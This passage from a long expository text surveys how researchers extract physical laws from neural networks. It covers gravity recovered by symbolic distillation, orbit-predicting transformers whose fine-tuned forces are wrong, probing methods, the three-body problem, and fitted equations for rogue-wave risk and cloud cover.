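One route to the law is symbolic distillation, which means training a network and then running symbolic regression on the outputs of one of its parts instead of on the raw data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues developed it in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) for graph networks, which treat a system as a set of bodies joined in pairs. A small network called the edge function takes two bodies and outputs a list of numbers, the message. Messages have the same role as forces, because the graph network adds up those that reach each body and another small network turns the total into an acceleration.

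Working on the parts separately greatly reduces the computation the search needs, as it did for AI Feynman. Here the network's design already separates the parts, so the program doesn't have to detect a split.

The graph structure alone didn't make the messages readable. Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles that attract each other by an inverse-square law in two dimensions, and let the network use messages of 100 numbers each. The true force accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in the most active message components. When they cut the messages to two numbers, the force accounted for 99.3 per cent. A penalty on large messages worked about as well (99.0 per cent), and in most of their simulations the network with this penalty also predicted best.

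Even a compact message is usually a rotated or stretched version of the force. If the same rotation applies to every message, it also applies to their sum, and the next part of the network can undo it, so training has no reason to prefer the force itself. In three dimensions, for example, symbolic regression returned

$$\frac{(0.021\,\Delta x-0.077\,\Delta y)\,m_2}{r^3},$$

which is the inverse-square force measured along a slanted direction. The search sometimes failed, especially when the messages weren't compact.

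In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from NASA's HORIZONS service. They trained on 30 years of data and kept another three years for testing. NASA produces these figures by fitting a detailed model of gravity to observations, so they are much less noisy than telescope readings and already follow the law of gravity closely.

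The network did not receive the masses and had to infer them, but Lemos and colleagues built in a good deal of other physics:

- Newton's second law. The network divides the total message at each body by one adjustable number, which therefore acts as the body's mass.
- Newton's third law. For each pair, the network computes one vector for one body and gives the other body its exact opposite.
- Translational symmetry. The network receives the displacements between bodies and never their absolute positions.
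- Rotational symmetry. Every training step turns the whole solar system by a random angle, which encourages the network to treat all directions alike.
- Logarithmic distances. The edge function receives the logarithm of the distance, and its output is the logarithm of the force's size.

The logarithms help more than they may appear to. The masses also enter as logarithms, and on these scales Newton's law is a plain weighted sum:

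$$\log F=\log G+\log m_1+\log m_2-2\log r.$$

The network still had to find the direction of the force, how its size depends on the masses and the distance, and the masses themselves. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

For the second stage, they recorded the edge function's output for 500 pairs of bodies at random moments. They gave the search the learned masses, the displacement and the distance, and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

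$$\vec F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r.$$

(The displacement $\vec r$ has length $r$, so dividing by $r^3$ gives an inverse-square force.)

The formula predicted the orbits in the three test years better than the network did, even though the search had fitted it to the network's outputs. The network's errors vary irregularly from one input to the next, and a short formula can't reproduce them, so it can be more accurate than the network if it has the right form. Cranmer and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation of dark matter, where the formula had a larger error than the network on the training data but a smaller one on unfamiliar cases.

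Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and estimated the masses again, which reduced the average error from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The masses of bodies that barely affect their neighbours, such as small moons, remained the hardest to estimate. A body's own mass cancels when the force on it is divided by that mass to get its acceleration, so the mass can be inferred only from how the body moves others.

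Researchers could find the force in this network because its designers had built in a part to represent it. As with AI Feynman, nobody had to work out how the network computes its outputs.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

A foundation model is a network trained on a large dataset so that people can adapt it to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network would learn Newton's law of gravity merely by learning to predict orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote them as sequences of positions, totaling about 20 billion tokens (the separate items that a transformer reads). A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its design included nothing about forces, masses or symmetry.

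The predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions ($R^2$ above 0.9999). One step ahead, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small set of new examples) to output forces instead of positions. For our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. When they ran symbolic regression on these predictions, with the two masses and the distance as inputs, they got a different formula for each of five samples.

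| Sample | Force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five equations don't contain the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple model that received the true state of each system (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and predicted the force from the two known examples with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search method were sufficient to find the law.

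Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The table is weak evidence for this, because all five samples are random draws from one test set and the predictions come from one fine-tuned network, so there is little reason to expect five different laws. A search for a formula returns one even when the predictions follow no short formula, and small differences between samples can then change which one it returns. The table does show that the fine-tuned network's predictions don't follow Newton's law.

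The size of the force is also hard to predict because it depends on the planet's own mass. As with the small moons, this mass hardly affects the recorded motion, so a network that sees only positions can't recover it. The comparison model received the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the search still returned a wrong formula, $m_1/e^r$. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses made no difference. The missing mass therefore can't explain all of the failures.

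### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state, and a network might fail to predict it for a reason specific to force. The inductive bias probe is a broader test that examines how a network generalizes from very few examples.

Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. The labels in each set were a different random weighted sum of the quantities that make up the true state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each set and collected its predictions for new inputs. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the probe calculates

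$$-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\bigl(\hat m_D(x)-\hat m_D(x')\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$. If the two inputs have almost the same state, any label calculated from the state is almost the same for both. A network that extrapolates from the state should then give similar predictions on every data set, and the result should be close to zero. If the states are very different, the predictions should often differ and the result should be well below zero. The transformer did poorly on both counts compared with a simple model that received the true state. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

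A network can predict the next item well without representing the full state, as long as it keeps the information needed for that prediction. Vafa and colleagues saw signs of this in the board game Othello. Networks they fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, and asked for the remaining 440 values. Most of the answers were poor. However, they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and these models are old as of late 2026.

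### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity that is fitted to match some quantity while the network's parameters stay fixed. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimate of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe of the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

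Internò and colleagues trace the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. During fine-tuning, the network's internal activity lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and one of the masses. This is much closer to Newton's law than $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, but still only an approximation.

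Both groups may be right, because they measured different things. The original transformer seems to have contained a fair amount of information about force, but fine-tuning on a new task did not use it. Internò and colleagues' result matters more for extracting a law from the network, while Vafa and colleagues' matters more for adapting the network to new problems.

Adding physics to the training improves predictions more reliably than it produces correct forces. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar transformers on systems with a single planet. Across five training runs, also training the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced its average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. They then fine-tuned several versions on 25 known forces per orbit and measured how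 well the predicted force directions agreed with the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement. The plain transformer scored 0.34 and the best version scored 0.54, the same score it would get if every predicted direction were 57 degrees off.

### Two steps of memory or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to represent force precisely without building in any law of motion. They changed how it receives positions, how it is trained and how many past positions it can use.

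Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than those for distant bins. The transformer had to learn from examples which bins were close together, and learned this only roughly. A linear probe of its token table recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances well. Using more bins makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues fitted a rule to a small experiment with sine waves, and it implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the learned map equally accurate. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

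When the transformer uses ordinary numbers for positions, small errors build up over a long orbit because each prediction is fed back in as an input. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted better than the binned version at every size of training set they tried.

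The remaining change was to the memory. Newton's law doesn't need a long history. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the last two positions and the current acceleration give the next position:

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a(\vec r_t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the transformer could use, then fitted linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's length, width and orientation. The table gives the approximate $R^2$.

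| Memory | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a two-step memory, the network represented the force almost perfectly, but with a 100-step memory it represented the ellipse instead. The 100-step network also predicted more accurately. An ellipse fitted to many positions averages out their errors, whereas an error in either of two positions directly affects the estimated velocity.

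This problem was easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set. Every planet orbited a star of the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. The two-step network had to represent an inverse-square force with a fixed constant, but it didn't have to learn how mass affects the force.

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe can show that a network contains a quantity in an easily readable form. It can't show that the network uses that quantity to make its predictions. The equation for the next position gives a particular reason for caution, because rearranging it turns the acceleration into a weighted sum of three successive positions:

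$$\vec a(\vec r_t)\approx\frac{\vec r_{t+1}-2\vec r_t+\vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

A network with a two-step memory receives two of these positions and outputs the third. A probe might therefore find the components of the force in any such network that predicts accurately, whatever its method. Finding the size of the force is better evidence, because no weighted sum of positions gives it. Liu and colleagues probed for that too. A stronger test would remove the force from the network's internal activity and check whether the predictions fail, as Nanda and colleagues did with the waves in modular addition.

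A probe's score also needs a comparison. The scores of about 0.9 in Liu and colleagues' table would look impressive alone, but they are for the quantity that each network represents less well. A probe can also detect only what someone thought to look for. Liu and colleagues knew about forces and ellipses in advance, and they name this as a limitation.

### Is the ellipse a failure?

Liu and colleagues describe the 100-step network as a curve-fitter that in effect memorises its training data. That seems too harsh, because an ellipse is also a simple formula. With the sun at one focus, the planet's distance in direction $\theta$ is

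$$r=\frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos(\theta-\omega)},$$

where $a$ is half the length of the ellipse, $e$ measures how elongated it is, and $\omega$ is the direction of the closest approach. Three numbers fix the whole path. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar point by contrasting smooth curves drawn through a planet's recorded positions in the sky with a Keplerian model that needs only a few adjustable numbers.

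Kepler's other results are just as compact. The program in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) found from the orbits of only 13 bodies that the square of the period divided by the cube of $a$ is the same for all of them. The network in *JEPA-Anything* (2026) learned from simulated orbits without physical labels, and its internal frequencies scaled as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in Kepler's law.

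In Vafa and colleagues' simulations the planets don't attract each other, and in Liu and colleagues' there is only one planet. Ellipses therefore describe the orbits exactly, and no amount of such data could show that Newton's law is better. The ellipse was the better choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind, but Newton's law covers more situations. If a second heavy planet joins the system, the paths are no longer exact ellipses, while the law needs only one more term. Training a network on isolated orbits gives it no incentive to handle that case.

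### A short law without a short answer

Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration at one moment. Finding its whole path, an ellipse, means solving an equation, and as with the pendulum, a short equation can have a long solution.

For two bodies the solution is nearly as short as the law. The shape of the orbit has a closed form, but the timing is more awkward. To find where a planet is at a given time, astronomers solve Kepler's equation,

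$$M=E-e\sin E,$$

where $M$ is the time since closest approach, scaled so that a full orbit is $2\pi$, and $E$ is an angle that fixes the planet's position. No finite formula in ordinary functions gives $E$, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. For $e=0.5$ and $M=1$, one starts with $E=1$ and keeps calculating $1+0.5\sin E$. The results are 1.421, 1.494, 1.499 and 1.499. Vafa and colleagues generated their training orbits by solving this equation.

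With three bodies, each acceleration has two terms instead of one, and the general problem has no closed-form solution, though some special cases do. Lagrange showed in 1772, for example, that three bodies can keep circling at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published an infinite series that converges to the solution for almost any starting arrangement, but too slowly to be useful for calculation. David Beloriszky estimated in 1930 that ordinary astronomical accuracy would take at least $10^{8{,}000{,}000}$ terms.

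Astronomers predict orbits by starting from the law of gravity and advancing the bodies in many small time steps. Lemos and colleagues did the same with their rediscovered formula to predict the orbits of 31 bodies. This works well for the planets over a few years. Prediction is much harder for three bodies of similar mass, because their motion is usually chaotic, which means tiny differences in the starting positions grow exponentially.

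In *Newton vs the machine*, Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained a network that takes a starting position and a time and outputs where the three bodies are at that time, without computing the steps in between. They restricted the problem to bodies of equal mass that start at rest and stay in a plane, so two numbers describe the start. The general problem takes 21 (three masses, nine position coordinates and nine velocity components), although symmetries reduce that somewhat. The network has ten hidden layers of 128 units and about 150,000 parameters. They trained it on 9,900 solutions from a very precise solver called Brutus.

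The best network covered about 3.9 units of time, where one unit is roughly the time a body takes to cross the system. Its average error was at most about a tenth of the starting distance between the centre and the farthest body. In Breen and colleagues' tests, the gap between nearby starting points typically grew by a factor of about 3.7 per unit of time. At that rate, the gap grows about 160-fold in 3.9 units and about 440,000-fold in ten, so a network that covers a longer period must learn a much more complicated function.

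The network took about a thousandth of a second per answer, on average 100,000 times less than Brutus. Brutus is slow because it is far more accurate, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary solver set to the network's level of accuracy. The network's outputs also failed to conserve energy. The error was usually about 1 per cent, but during close encounters it could reach ten times the energy itself. Adding a correction step reduced typical errors to about 0.001 per cent.

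Breen and colleagues' network approximates the solution for one family of starting points and a limited time. The law of gravity does not appear in its inputs or outputs, and the network can't handle unequal masses or bodies that start in motion. Extracting a formula from it would be harder than it was for Lemos and colleagues, because no short formula for the solution is known.

Later work has extended the problem to three bodies. Kumar (2021), in *Differential Euler*, proposed testing networks on gradually more complex three-body data to see whether they can replace solvers. Kollias and Matzakos (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, instead build the law into training by penalising a network for departing from Newton's equations, then use the network to look for orbits that repeat.

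Networks do better when the question is less detailed. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics*, simulated 160,000 triple-star systems close to the boundary between holding together and breaking up. From the starting conditions alone, their most accurate trained model correctly predicted in 80.5 per cent of cases whether a system and its slightly altered copies would all survive, compared with 61.9 per cent for a standard formula that astronomers use. After seeing about the first 5 per cent of a simulation, a trained model ranked a surviving system above one that broke up in 96.5 per cent of pairs. Predicting the orbits themselves was much harder. Every model tested on long forecasts drifted further from the true motion as the forecast went on, including large models already trained on many other kinds of time series.

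## Rogue waves and cloud cover

Lemos and colleagues could check their result against Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687. Oceanographers have no agreed formula for how often extreme waves occur, and climate scientists have none for how much of the sky clouds cover under given conditions. Researchers have found short equations that predict both quite well, but without an accepted law for comparison, it is harder to tell whether such an equation describes the underlying physics or only fits the data.

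### From 158 buoys to 24 networks

A rogue wave is more than twice as high, from crest to trough, as the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (*Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, 2023) looked for a formula that gives the chance of such a wave from the state of the sea. They used 1.4 billion waves recorded by 158 buoys off the coasts of the United States and its overseas territories, about 700 years of recordings in all. To keep the data manageable, they made each data point a description of the sea at one moment and the height of the highest of the next 100 waves. The resulting 12.9 million data points include over 100,000 rogue waves, or roughly one in every 13,000 waves.

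A network uses any association that helps it predict, including accidental ones. Häfner and colleagues therefore began by drawing a diagram of the causes that oceanographers have proposed, such as waves that happen to pile up, waves that exchange energy, and waves that break. They allowed their networks to use only quantities that have a place in this diagram. The version they settled on has five:

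- Crest-trough correlation, $r$: how closely the depth of a trough matches the height of the crest beside it. It is close to 1 when high crests come with equally deep troughs.
- Steepness, $\varepsilon$: the significant wave height times $2\pi$, divided by the wavelength.
- Directional spread, $\sigma$: how widely the waves' directions vary, in radians.
- Bandwidth, $b$: how widely the waves' energy is spread over different frequencies.
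- Relative depth, $d$: the depth of the water divided by the wavelength.

They also restricted which inputs could interact. The network they chose has the form

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=f_1(r)+f_2(\varepsilon,\sigma,b,d)+\text{constant},$$

where $P$ is the probability of a rogue wave and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are learned by separate parts of the network. This is a looser relative of the generalised additive model, in which every input has a curve of its own.

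Häfner and colleagues trained 24 such networks with different inputs and groupings, and measured how much better each one predicted than always guessing the average rate. They also tested stability by retraining each network on 14 subsets of the data, such as winter, shallow water or southern California, and measuring how much its predictions changed. They did this because a real cause should work the same way everywhere, while an accidental association is likely to change with the conditions.

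| Inputs | Prediction score (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ alone | 4.51 | 8.2 |
| Three inputs, without $r$ | −0.13 | 24.8 |
| The five above (chosen) | 6.06 | 11.3 |
| Eight inputs | 6.60 | 17.0 |

Networks with more inputs generally predicted better but were less stable. The five-input network was chosen as a compromise because using more or fewer inputs gains little on one measure and loses a lot on the other. Leaving out $r$ made the results much worse, although the European weather centre's rogue-wave forecast at the time didn't use it.

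### The rogue-wave equation

The last step was symbolic distillation, the two-stage method that Lemos and colleagues used for gravity. The search returned a front of formulas that approximate the network's output, and Häfner and colleagues picked this one:

$$P=\exp\!\left[-12+3.8\,r-\tfrac12\ln\sigma+66\,\varepsilon^2-\sqrt{\varepsilon}-\frac{0.23\,\varepsilon}{d\,b}\right].$$

One unusually dangerous sea has $r=0.88$, a spread of 13 degrees (0.227 radians), $\varepsilon=0.008$, $d=0.6$ and $b=0.14$. The part with $r$ gives −8.66, the spread adds 0.74, and the three steepness terms together subtract about 0.11. The total is −8.02, so $P$ is 0.00033, or one wave in about 3,000. The network gives the same figure. If a wave passes every ten seconds, that means a rogue wave about every eight hours. In the safest seas, the network's estimate falls to one wave in 100,000, or a rogue wave about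 every twelve days.

The five parts of the exponent differ in how well anyone understands them.

The part with $r$ matches an existing theory. Tayfun's formula, which assumes that waves simply add up, gives the logarithm of the probability as $-16/(1+r)$. At $r=1$ this equals −8 and has a slope of 4, so near that point it is approximately $-12+4r$. The search found $-12+3.8r$ without being given Tayfun's formula, which is a good sign that it found a real relationship.

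The spread term makes the probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$, so rogue waves are more likely when nearly all the waves travel in one direction. No existing theory gives this expression. It also can't be right for very small spreads, because the probability would become infinite. The buoys recorded hardly any seas with a spread below 0.2 radians. Häfner and colleagues suggest replacing the term with $(1-\sigma)/(1+\sigma)$, which stays finite at zero and differs from the original by about 5 per cent between 20 and 90 degrees.

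The term $66\varepsilon^2$ represents the known tendency of steep waves to form sharper, higher crests. The term $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ lowers the risk as steepness increases. In deep water, where the last term has little effect, the risk falls with steepness up to about 0.024 and rises after that. The fall may be due to waves breaking, or, as Häfner and colleagues acknowledge, it may be an artefact of the buoys' sensors.

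The last term matters in shallow water. Dividing steepness by relative depth cancels the wavelength and leaves $2\pi$ times the wave height divided by the water depth, which is the central quantity in the theory of shallow-water waves. High waves in shallow water break before they can become rogue waves. The dependence on $b$ is less convincing, because existing theory usually pairs bandwidth with directional spread. Häfner and colleagues suspect the term is incomplete.

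The equation predicted slightly worse than the network in every subset of the data from buoys kept out of training, and better than existing theories in all but one (shallow seas with strongly distorted waves). Its probabilities are also well calibrated, with predicted odds typically differing from observed odds by about 15 per cent. So the function the network learned is close to a short formula, though nobody has worked out how the network computes it.

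### Why distillation often fails

Distillation is usually less successful on everyday data. *Teaching the Teacher* (Dhar, Fong and Motani, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the network and the search. An ordinary network can fit data well with a function that rises and falls sharply between neighbouring points, but a search that favours short formulas produces smooth ones, which can't match those sharp changes.

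They measured this by each function's average slope, meaning how much its output changes when its inputs change slightly. On a standard data set of Californian house prices, the network's average slope was 34.9, compared with 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the data. The network was also more accurate, explaining 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 43 per cent for the formula.

Their remedy is to penalise steep slopes during training. Instead of minimising only the prediction error, the network minimises

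$$\text{error}+\lambda\times\text{average squared slope},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a moderate penalty, the house-price network's average slope fell to 0.39 and its accuracy to 56 per cent, still better than the direct formula on both counts. Dhar and colleagues then distilled formulas from ordinary and smoothed networks on 20 data sets, with 50 runs on each. These are some of the results for the formulas, as the share of variation they explained in new data.

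| Data set | From an ordinary network | From a smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| Fuel economy of cars | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| Artificial data (Friedman #1) | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| FIFA football data | 11.1% | 33.5% |
| Cholesterol | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Brazilian houses | 1.4% | 4.1% |

Smoothing helped on all 20 data sets, but the median gain was only about three percentage points, and three data sets accounted for more than half of the total gain. Even with smoothing, 14 of the 20 formulas explained less than half of the variation. The comparison doesn't include formulas fitted directly to the data, so it can't show how often fitting a network first is worthwhile.

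The artificial data come from a known short formula that contains a sine, but the search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it ran for just ten generations. Its results therefore don't show that these problems have no short formula.

The rogue-wave problem was probably easier because the network was small, it had only five inputs, and its designers had limited how those inputs could interact. Distillation could also help more there, because each buoy record shows only whether a rogue wave occurred, which is a very noisy indication of a probability of one in several thousand. The network turns millions of these yes/no records into smooth estimates of the probability, which are much easier to fit.

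### Cloud cover as a front of models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Most clouds are smaller than that, so the model needs a rule that estimates how much of a cell is cloudy from averages such as the cell's temperature and humidity. The rule matters because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat.

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a better rule for cloud cover. Their training data came from simulations by the German climate model ICON, which covered two 40-day periods with cells only 2.5 kilometres wide, small enough to represent individual storms. They averaged the output over cells of about 80 kilometres and looked for the rule that best recovers the cloud cover from the averages. They fitted formulas directly to this output instead of distilling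 a network. They had also tried AI Feynman, but found that its reliance on a network's slopes caused trouble with data this untidy.

They compared the candidates on an accuracy-complexity front, with the number of fitted parameters as the measure of complexity. The table converts their errors to percentage points of cloud cover. (Some entries are bounds, and the parameter counts for the networks are approximate.)

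| Rule | Inputs | Fitted parameters | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira scheme (2001) | 3 or more | 2 | over 17 |
| Sundqvist scheme (1989), used in ICON | 3 | 4 each for land and sea | over 15 |
| Xu-Randall scheme (1996) | 3 | 2 | over 13 |
| Best polynomial | up to 11 | about 12 | 13.8 |
| New equation | 5 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Small network | 5 | about 1,000 | about 8 |
| Large network | 24 | about 10,000 | 5.5 |

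Xu-Randall is the only one of the three older schemes on the Pareto front, and it is the simplest scheme there. For each of the other two, some alternative is more accurate and at least as simple.

The front can also show where a network's advantage comes from, and *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) recommends this use in atmospheric science. The small network has the same five inputs as the equation, so the difference between 10.2 and about 8 shows that the equation isn't the best function of those inputs. The further drop to 5.5 comes mostly from the additional inputs. A climate scientist can then decide whether either improvement is worth losing a readable rule.

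### The cloud equation

With the constants rounded, the equation for the cloudy fraction of a cell is

$$\begin{aligned}f={}&0.44+1.16\,h-0.0145\,t+2.03\,h^2+0.00066\,t^2h\\&+0.2\,g^2(g+3)-\frac{1}{w/1.16+i/0.31+1.06}.\end{aligned}$$

Here $h$ is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, and $t$ is the temperature minus its average of 257 kelvin (−16 °C). The variable $g$ is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and $w$ and $i$ are the amounts of cloud water and cloud ice in milligrams per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. A cell with no cloud water or ice automatically gets 0.

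The first line gives more cloud cover in humid, cold air. A small change in humidity changes cloud cover more when the air is already humid, as in the older Sundqvist scheme. The fraction at the end removes cloud from cells that contain little water or ice. A milligram of ice counts for nearly four times as much as a milligram of water, and Grundner and colleagues derive roughly this ratio from how water and ice are distributed in the fine-scale simulation.

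The term with $g$ is the most interesting because the older schemes have nothing like it. When Grundner and colleagues removed it, the errors grew over the sea, about a kilometre up, where warm air lies on top of cooler air. These are the conditions for marine stratocumulus, thin sheets of low cloud that climate models are known to underestimate. The air just above such a sheet is very dry, so humidity drops sharply with height, and averaging over a thick layer hides the moist part. For example, take a cell at 12 °C with a relative humidity of 0.70 and 50 milligrams of cloud water. If humidity doesn't change with height, the equation gives a cover of 20 per cent. If humidity falls by 2 per kilometre, the term adds 80 percentage points and the cell is completely overcast.

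### From the simulation to the real atmosphere

Grundner and colleagues then tested the rules on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. None worked well at first, partly because ERA5 and the earlier data contain very different amounts of cloud water and ice. They then refitted each rule's parameters to a single column of air at a single moment, which reduced the equation's typical error to 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the five-input network. With a year of data from the column, the network became more accurate than the equation. A formula with few parameters needs little data to adapt, but it also stops improving sooner as more data is added.

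Refitting the constants made the equation about six times less sensitive to water and ice, and shrank the term with $g$ by almost 90 per cent. Removing that term entirely did not reduce accuracy on ERA5. So the equation's constants are unlike the $G$ in Newton's law, which has the same value for every pair of bodies.

A rule that does well on stored data can still fail inside a climate model, where its errors affect the weather it receives as input at the next step. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put the equation into the climate model ICON. With the equation's original constants, the model's balance of incoming and outgoing radiation was far from the observed one. They then automatically tuned 24 of the model's parameters, including the equation's ten constants, starting with two-day simulations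 and working up to a year. For a fair comparison, they tuned the old version of ICON by the same method.

Over 20 simulated years, the typical error in average cloud cover was 9.9 percentage points with the new equation and 11.7 with the old scheme. The error fell by 76 per cent over the Southern Ocean and by between 20 and 53 per cent in the stratocumulus regions off the western coasts of the continents. Most other quantities, such as rainfall, were about as accurate as before, and the excess of cloud over Canada and Greenland got worse. These results are better evidence for the equation than its score on the training simulation, because they were compared mainly with satellite observations. They also suggest that the gradient term is useful after all, since the improvement is largest where stratocumulus is common, but the comparison can't isolate that term's effect because the new equation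 replaced the entire rule.

Grundner and colleagues also ran the model with the sea surface four degrees warmer. Total cloud cover fell by 1.65 per cent and cloud tops rose, as climate scientists expect. This shows that the equation doesn't break down in a warmer climate, but there are no observations to test whether its predictions for that climate are right.

### Does a fitted equation explain anything?

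In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), the philosopher Beisbart asks when a network's successful prediction lets a scientist understand why something happened. Beisbart's first condition is that the network must contain an explanation, which involves something like a law, a cause, a mechanism, or a pattern of reasoning that unifies many phenomena. The explanation must also be largely correct, and the scientist must have good reason to accept it and be able to reason with it. Ordinary networks usually don't get past the first condition, because nobody knows whether they contain an explanation. Beisbart describes an apparent exception, Lemos and colleagues' network, as "explanation in, explanation out" because its design already contained Newton's framework.

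A short formula helps with one of these conditions, since people can reason with it, but it doesn't automatically satisfy the others. As Beisbart points out, fitting a bell curve to people's heights doesn't explain why they are that tall.

The first part of the rogue-wave equation describes waves adding up, and its explanation comes from Tayfun's earlier theory. The spread term is a pattern that still needs an explanation. Häfner and colleagues required the formula to contain all five inputs and at least two terms with steepness, to allow for the different ways in which steepness acts. The several steepness terms are therefore not independent evidence of several mechanisms.

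Unrecorded causes are a more serious problem. Häfner and colleagues had too little data on local winds, currents and the shape of the seabed, so their equation averages over them. Suppose that, among seas with the same five measurements, half have a strong opposing current and a risk of one in 5,000, and the other half have a risk of one in 20,000. The correct average is one in 8,000. A formula that gives this figure is perfectly calibrated, but it understates the risk for ships in the first half and overstates it for ships in the second. Beisbart raises the related problem that an input may seem to matter only because it changes together with an unrecorded cause. Testing for stability across 14 kinds of sea makes this less likely, but only for causes that differ among those subsets.

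The cloud equation also averages over how moisture is arranged within a cell. Grundner and colleagues found that all the rules they tested became more accurate with smaller cells, even without retraining. Smaller cells contain less variation in moisture, so this is expected if that variation causes part of the error.

Other formulas may fit about as well. Grundner and colleagues' searches produced about 600 equations, and the five best of those the paper lists have typical errors between 10.2 and 10.3 percentage points, yet they imply different physics. In the chosen equation, the effect of falling humidity peaks at 2 per kilometre, vanishes at 3 and then becomes strongly negative. In the fifth-best, the effect is proportional to $g^2$ and keeps growing. Gradients steeper than 3 per kilometre are very rare in the data, so the data provide little basis for choosing between the two. A scientist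 who inferred a mechanism from either formula would be relying on a small difference in the score.

These objections show that a good fit isn't enough for an explanation, but they also show that faults in short formulas can be easy to find and fix. One line of algebra shows that the spread term becomes infinite at zero, and Häfner and colleagues could propose a replacement straight away. Grundner and colleagues found a similar fault by calculating where their equation's slope with respect to humidity is zero. At average temperature and below a humidity of about 32 per cent, the equation predicted more cloud as the air got drier. They fixed this by not letting the humidity in the formula go below that point, which affected about 1 per cent of cases. Their 24-input network has a comparable fault at humidities above 95 per cent, which would be difficult to repair in the same way.

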